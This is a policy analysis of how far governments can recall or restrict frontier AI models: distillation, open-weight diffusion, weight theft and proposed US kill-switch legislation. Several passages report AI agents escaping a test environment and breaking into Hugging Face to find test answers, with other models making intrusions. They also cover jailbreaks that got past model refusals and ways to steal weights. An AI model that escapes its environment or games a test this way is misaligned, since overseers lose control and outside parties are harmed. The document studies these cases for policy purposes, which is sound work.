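Distillation can clearly have a large effect. DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its stronger R1 model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47%. But the examples from R1 included its complete chains of reasoning, and American developers mostly hide their models' reasoning from customers.

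The Chinese laboratories took more than 16 million exchanges from Claude, by Anthropic's count. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 460 times as many. The copied answers could not have supplied most of what a model knows, but 16 million is twenty times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Distillation could explain much of how well Chinese models reason and follow instructions, but much less of their general knowledge.

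Exploit writing is also harder to copy, because American models usually refuse to show it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor exploit results. If so, classifiers slow the spread of dangerous skills even when they fail to stop the copying of harmless ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer can do this without another model's answers, which limits the protection classifiers offer. For hacking at least, the view that distillation is one factor among several therefore fits the evidence better than the American official's view does.

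Epoch roughly estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If the estimates are about right, Moonshot roughly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about a tenth of the computation. This supports Helen Toner's point that a fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper to reach, and it suggests that chip controls can't hold back an old capability for very long.

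Chip controls may still lengthen the lag behind the newest models. DeepSeek acknowledged in its report on V3.2 that the model's knowledge was narrower than that of leading closed models because it had trained with less computation. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The average age of a laboratory's newest model is half the interval between releases, so going from six months to twelve would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at launch as before. The lag of the best open-weight model would grow by less, because another laboratory could release one in the meantime.

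### Whether five months is long enough

The claim that capabilities eventually spread is well supported for hacking, but less secure for other dangers, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about them from its cyber tests. It also depends on somebody choosing to publish the weights. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks, but a company could decide to wait longer.

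There is weaker evidence that capabilities spread too fast for delay to help. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But many organisations take longer than five months to install fixes. Five months therefore seems long enough to help a well-staffed software company but too short for a hospital running old equipment.

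Some defences depend less on the length of the head start than on how quickly companies ship security fixes. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in Firefox's source code, but users had not yet received them. GLM-5.3 had help in this test, as did the small models in AISLE's test, but a real attacker could get the same help by reading the published code. Shipping fixes to users sooner after publishing them would permanently close the gap that these attacks exploit. Restricting a model for another year would not, because new fixes appear all the time.

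So far nobody has publicly shown that GLM-5.3 caused a wave of serious attacks. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of none by October 6 and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This is somewhat reassuring, but by then the weights had been public for only 39 days, and victims can rarely tell which model helped write an attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the alarm may exceed the threat, but it relies on tests of Kimi K3, which was much worse at writing exploits than GLM-5.3.

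### Why nobody can recall a download

Withdrawing a model after people have downloaded its weights means finding every copy. If there were 1,000 copies and investigators had a 99% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding them all would be about 0.004%. They would also have trouble recognising the copies. Websites often detect banned files by comparing digital fingerprints, but changing a single number in the weights gives the file a new fingerprint.

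Many holders would also be outside any one government's reach. GLM-5.3 comes from Beijing, and its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, lets anyone download it and includes the few lines of code needed to run it. If the United States ordered Hugging Face to take the page down, people could still use Chinese download sites or get the file from one another.

Most of a model's safeguards also stay behind when its weights leave the developer's servers. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and with training that teaches it to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems run beside the model on Z.ai's own service, so only the training comes with the weights. CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Doing so with GLM-5.3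 may take little effort, since simple techniques got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

AISI concludes that developers permanently lose control of a model once they publish it, and the history of published code supports this. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. American investigators looked into whether he had broken export law but closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then, people around the world were using PGP. In 2013 the State Department told a Texas group to take down its plans for a 3D-printable gun, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

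AI weights have followed the same pattern at least once. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the model stayed in circulation and hobbyists built many others from it.

### What a government can still reach

Despite these failures, a government may still be able to reduce the use of software after its release. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions in August 2022 on Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, the program kept running because it had no central operator to shut down. But *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found an immediate and lasting fall in its use. Law-abiding users left, and many companies that connected people to it stopped doing so.

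A government could put similar pressure on the businesses around an open-weight model. Hugging Face and the largest cloud providers are American companies, and they would probably obey a lawful order to stop offering a particular model. A ban would also keep most banks, hospitals and software firms from using it, because they have lawyers and auditors. It would make the model harder to get for casual misusers, who might not look for another download site.

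Hardware requirements give governments a little more control. Cornelißen reports that even a heavily compressed GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, which is far more than an ordinary computer has and would take three of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres. Many people would have to rent machines, so a cloud company could close their accounts if it learned what they were doing. But a criminal group could buy the hardware, and the hardware needed for a given capability shrinks over time. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

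Such measures are least effective against foreign intelligence services, which have their own computers and don't need Hugging Face. Banning American businesses from using the model would also take it away from defenders, so a ban after release would often hurt honest users more than dangerous ones.

The developer's licence offers even less control. According to IT之家, GLM-5.3 is free for commercial use, and only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service. This requirement covers the giant cloud companies, which are easy to regulate anyway, but not small hosting firms.

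### Protection built into the weights

Since a developer can't add safeguards to copies it no longer controls, researchers have tried to build protection into the weights before release. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

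O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training.

Still, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which one modern data-centre chip can do in less than a day. The study therefore doesn't show what a well-funded laboratory could do in a month. The models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection against a person who already has the right documents.

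Filtering is limited in practice because nobody can label all the dangerous text correctly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed this by steering what a model learned about biology into one designated part of its weights and then erasing that part. An attacker needed seven times as many training steps to restore the knowledge as after a standard method of making a finished model forget. The model was small and trained on Wikipedia, so it is hard to know how the method would work on frontier models.

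Attempts to make a finished model resist tampering have been less successful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained against simulated attacks kept their safeguards through thousands of steps of further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues, 2024) then showed that small changes to the test could make such safeguards fail. A developer who relied on the first result might overestimate a model's safeguards and release it, and could not withdraw the weights after reading the second.

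Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking, because a coding model has to understand bugs. Removing enough text to stop GLM-5.3 from writing exploits would probably also make it worse at ordinary coding, and Z.ai sells it largely as a coding model.

A developer can also test before release how dangerous a model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before the company released it. The retrained model was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI used these results to support releasing the weights.

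Comparing a model with other open models is a sensible test, but if each developer may publish something slightly more dangerous than what is already available, a series of small steps can reach a level of danger that nobody would have approved in one. A fixed limit avoids this. All of these precautions also depend on developers being willing to take them, and the federal voluntary framework contains no such request to open-weight developers.

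### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can gain its capabilities without having to catch up. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the machines that run the model. They defined five levels of security and judged that the highest, meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states, was not yet achievable. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim to stop the most sophisticated states.

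One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the files are large. A thief would need about 28 hours to take a one-terabyte model at ten megabytes a second, and nearly twelve days at one megabyte a second. That gives a company time to notice the theft if somebody is watching, but OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face intrusion in July, which is discouraging.

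The best-documented leaks did not require such an effort, because they came from people who already had the weights. Llama leaked after Meta sent it to researchers. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Sending the weights to more partners creates more places they can leak from, but letting those partners use a hosted model does not. The forum users who reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could close their access.

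Unlike publication, theft may also spread a capability without any public sign, because a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret. If officials were mainly worried about that state, the theft would defeat the purpose of restricting the model, though the restriction could still keep it from criminals. Recalling the hosted version would not affect the stolen copy, and it would take the model away from defenders who might need it against the thief.

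## Would a statute cure the defects?

A new law can change who may order a hosted model offline, on what evidence and for how long, but it cannot retrieve a model file that people have downloaded or a thief has copied. On July 23, 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills that would make such changes.

The longer of two U.S. House bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. It comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The shorter bill, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power.

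Neither bill is close to becoming law. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the other bill since it was introduced and referred to two committees on the same day. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends in early January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a House that Democrats control. They would also compete with a proposal from three other members, published on November 19 as Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

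### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to take one of three forms:

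- the model gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means only that the risk is present or impending, so the Secretary would not have to wait for damage before issuing an order. An order could cover development and internal use as well as service to customers. It could also apply only to one group of users, one kind of use, or the model's operation without a particular safeguard.

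The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there was no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The order would have to describe the danger, the criteria for lifting the restriction, and a fix if one was possible.

The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define adequate evidence, and it lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer. It also makes no exception for classified evidence at this stage, an omission intelligence agencies would probably resist.

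A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

The federal district court in Washington would review final orders on an expedited schedule, and the losing side could appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court could set aside an order that was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", which is the ordinary test that export law excludes. But no court could review a provisional order unless a final one followed, except on claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. A developer that believed a particular order was punishment for its speech would apparently have to wait for a final order, and if the provisional order lapsed, the developer might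 never get a ruling. Judges might well object, given how much weight the Supreme Court put on prompt review in the film-censorship cases.

A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also bar any department, official or president from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure, and a developer could sue to stop anyone who tried. This looks like a direct answer to the June letter, but the bar applies only when officials give that ground. Commerce could restrict a model because of some lesser danger, or because foreign spies might use it, and argue that the bar did not apply. Officials would then have more freedom to act on a moderate risk than on a catastrophic one.

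### A duty to keep an off switch

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have to require covered companies, within 90 days of enactment, to keep the technical ability to stop a system from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving customers who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A rule requiring such a fallback would reduce the harm a recall does to hospitals and banks.

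The department could order a company to use these controls only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds. In the first, a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction. In the second, it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. In the fourth, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario, it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

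A company would have 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the petition would not pause the order. The department would have five days to answer, and its silence would count as a refusal. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no criteria for lifting it. It requires a report to Congress but does not expressly require the department to give the company written reasons. Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

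This harsher bill is better for companies in one respect. A company could challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit immediately and would have 60 days to do so, whereas the FRONTIER Act would keep most claims out of court while an order was provisional.

### Recall in Europe and registration in China

European Union law already includes a recall power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". Although the article calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to 150 days of the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day.

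The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers binding. Anthropic's June settlement with Commerce followed a similar course, but the European procedure is set out in a published law. The Act as adopted in 2024 let the Commission enforce its rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act focused on high-risk systems and did not change this date.

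China controls release more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has expected providers to complete registration before they open such a service to the public. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie to everyone at the end of August 2023, after obtaining approval.

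A 2024 technical standard requires at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. China therefore shows that a government can gate hundreds of hosted services before release. But the gate mostly screens for content, including political content, and a good score on such tests is weak evidence of how a model would behave when used by a skilled hacker. The measures also exempt developers that offer no service to the public in China.

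The table sets the four designs side by side.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act | China's registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred | A breach of the rules or a systemic risk | The launch of a service to the public |
| Proof required | A preliminary determination, then a written finding backed by adequate evidence | A determination that the incident occurred | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | The provider shows that its service passes |
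| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission | Cyberspace Administration |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit stated | No limit stated | Until the service registers |
| Review | Hearing within Commerce; courts only after a final order | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | EU courts | Little independent review |
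| Main penalty | $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service |
| Hosted models | Covered above a computing threshold | Covered if the company earns enough from them | Covered | Covered if offered to the public in China |
| Internal models | Covered | Doubtful | Mostly outside the Act | Not covered |
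| Open-weight models | Covers publication, but few holders of copies | Publishers not covered as written | Covers the provider, but not existing copies | Covers a hosted version, but not the file |

### The June jailbreak under the two bills

The Kill Switch Act would have given the government no power over Fable 5 in June. Nobody had died, no one has reported $100 million in damage, and the model had not resisted a shutdown. A lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but researchers at Amazon found the bypass, probably in the kind of structured testing that the bill excludes. To stop Fable 5, officials would have had to use export law again, the approach Lieu's office had complained about.

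The bill's revenue test might also exempt newly released models. A covered company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Broadband Breakfast reads this as revenue from the system in question. On that reading, the bill could not cover a new model until the January after its release at the earliest, so the model would be exempt during the months when it is least understood. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means all of a company's expensive AI systems together, revenue from Anthropic's earlier models would count and Fable 5 could be covered from its release. Congress could remove the ambiguity by changing a few words.

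The FRONTIER Act fits the June case better, although the evidence might not have been enough. Amazon had demonstrated a few vulnerabilities and one exploit, far short of a billion dollars of damage. The Secretary's case would have rested on the NSA's reported view that the guardrails could be removed, exposing the full abilities of Mythos 5. That might support a preliminary determination, but to sustain it at a hearing, officials would have had to show Anthropic the NSA's findings and explain how someone could widen the bypass, which they have never done in public.

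Anthropic would have answered that other models could do the same things. The bill is unclear on whether that would be a defence. It counts help with a cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", and anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5. But a separate clause excludes information that the public can get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", which suggests the drafters did not want one model's availability to excuse another. The two sides argued about this for much of June, and the bill would not have settled it.

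The timetable could have been slower than the real one. Suppose Commerce had served a provisional order on Friday, June 12, and Anthropic had asked for a hearing on Monday, June 15. The Secretary could have taken until July 15 to decide, and the order could have stayed in force for another week. Fable 5 actually came back on July 1. A separate application to lift the order would have required an answer within 14 days, by June 29, close to when Commerce lifted its controls.

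Under the bill, Anthropic would have known from the first day what the government wanted fixed, and Congress would have had a copy of the order within three days. The public might have learned less, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. If a provisional order simply expired after 45 days, the government would not have to publish anything about it.

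### The Hugging Face breach under the two bills

In July, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company, which is much closer to what the Kill Switch Act's sponsors describe. The exclusion for structured testing could still defeat an order. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said the incident occurred "during an internal evaluation". OpenAI could argue that the agents were working on the test the whole time, because they broke in to look for the test's answers.

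Under the bill, the test probably ended at Hugging Face's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production systems. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. A company facing a shutdown order would rely on that phrase.

Even without the exclusion, the department would have to fit the breach into one of the four kinds of incident. No public estimate puts the damage near $100 million. That leaves loss of control, which requires a goal that the developer did not intend. OpenAI had intended the agents to solve the test, and the objectionable part was how they went about it. The department could reply that breaking into a stranger's database was itself an unintended goal, and a court might agree. The draft on Lieu's website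 is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so it was presumably written without this case in mind. An amendment ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment could settle most of these questions.

The bill might also not cover the stronger of the two models involved, because OpenAI never offered it to customers. Broadband Breakfast treats the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, but the text is a little more open than that. A company is covered only if it offers an expensive AI system to others, but a system is covered based on the cost of its computing power alone. The department could argue that OpenAI is covered because of its public models and that the order can then reach its private ones.

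The FRONTIER Act avoids these arguments because it expressly covers internal use and its definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for tests. The definition lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of three forms of harm. The Secretary would still have to show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, presumably by arguing that agents that attacked Hugging Face might attack a hospital or a power company next. That risk would also have to be present or impending. The intrusion ended on July 13 and OpenAI connected it to its own test on July 20, so an order would have been hard to justify if OpenAI had already stopped the test and isolated the model.

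Faster reporting might have mattered more than an order. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred, or by about July 23 in OpenAI's case. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days, or until about August 4. Neither period starts until the company realises what has happened, which took OpenAI seven days after the intrusion ended. The FRONTIER Act also does not define "loss of control", so Google might have decided that its models' three intrusions did not qualify because the models had stopped by themselves.

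### Weights that anyone can download

The Kill Switch Act defines a covered company as one that operates an expensive AI system, makes it available through a programmatic interface, hosted service or similar mechanism, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A company that only publishes weights does not run the model for anybody, and it may earn nothing from the downloads. The definition therefore excludes it, unless a court accepts that a download page is "similar" to a hosted service.

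A cloud company that runs someone else's weights could meet all three requirements. That closes a gap for hosted models, because the developer cannot itself switch off a copy on a service such as Amazon's Bedrock.

Homeland Security would have to update the definition each year and consider, among other factors, how companies make weights available, so it could extend the definition to companies that publish their weights. But it would then have to require those companies to be able to stop the model from running, which they cannot do once other people have copies of the weights. The rule would therefore either ban publication or require something impossible.

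The FRONTIER Act counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so the Secretary could order a developer to withhold its weights or take down a download page. An order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, as well as later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, so on paper it covers distillation. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order, and a laboratory in Beijing that trains on an American model's outputs is unlikely to obey.

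The computing threshold is a more basic weakness. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch roughly estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of that and GPT-5 about two-thirds. Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Training a model to a given level of capability takes less computation each year, so a growing number of dangerous models could fall below the threshold. The EU's law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it also lets the Commission designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. Congress would do well to copy that second provision.

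### Developers, the new office and the states

Obernolte presented his bill, the FRONTIER Act, as giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Some campaigners would object that it lets developers set too many of the rules themselves. In a letter of September 16 published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. The letter was about Senate legislation in general, but its concern applies to the FRONTIER Act, under which each large developer would write its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and use it to decide whether to release the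 model. Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator, which would report at least every six months and tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. This would apply only to a company that over three years has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The evaluators would need unrestricted access and would have to show they are independent of the industry. But each developer would choose and pay its own, and evaluators might learn that they lose clients by being strict. Commerce could revoke the licence of an evaluator that approves unsafe models, so the evaluators' reliability would depend largely on how closely Commerce watches them.

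That job would fall to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, without the Senate confirmation that Commerce's under secretaries normally need, and could overrule the Under Secretary on any emergency order. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would then have to license evaluators and review incident reports. The bill authorises no budget for any of this, and its only fees pay for a register of developers. CAISI already lacks money and a confirmed director, and Congress might be about to create a second office with the same problems. If the office were understaffed, the Secretary would have less expert advice on when to issue an emergency order and when to lift it.

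The FRONTIER Act would override closely related state laws, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes such laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. In its letter, the coalition warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Developers would reply that three overlapping sets of reports add cost without improving safety much.

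Trahan has since moved towards the critics. The proposal she summarized on November 19 would keep more protective state laws and override only weaker ones, but according to Broadband Breakfast no new bill text had followed. Lieu also opposes any bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. The original text seems to leave intact a state's power to stop a model. It would prevent a state from requiring approval before release, but a governor's emergency order does not clearly fall under disclosure, auditing or reporting, and the clause on exclusive powers binds only federal officials.

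### The complaints that legislation can meet

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The FRONTIER Act deals well with the first two questions and partly with the third. Unlike the June order, an order under the Act would come with stated reasons, at least for the company concerned. The Act would also restore ordinary court review, although a dispute as short as the one in June would still end before a judge could hear it.

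Neither bill requires officials to treat equally capable models alike, though Anthropic's proposal would. Both bills would still make treatment more equal indirectly, because a developer challenging a final order could ask the court why a comparable rival stayed online, and the Secretary might lose without a good answer. Pressure without an order is harder to address. A developer could sue over a request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 if officials made it because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but few companies would sue the department that also decides on their export licences.

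However it is drafted, a statute cannot stop an approved user's contractor from sharing a login or a foreign laboratory from catching up. The 72-hour reporting rule also covers stolen weights, so officials would hear of a theft sooner, but they could not undo it. Congress could still require an order to end once it is no longer useful. A provisional order followed by one final order can last up to 135 days, and open-weight models matched Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits after 143 days. By the Secretary's first or second renewal, anyone might therefore be able to download a model as dangerous as the restricted one.

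The FRONTIER Act requires a new finding at each renewal, which is the right time to check whether the restriction still makes any capability harder to get. But if the courts decided that help from another AI model never counts as publicly available, the Secretary could keep renewing an order against a hosted model while an equally capable one circulated freely. Congress could prevent this by requiring the Secretary to consider, at each renewal, what comparable models, including open-weight ones, already offer.
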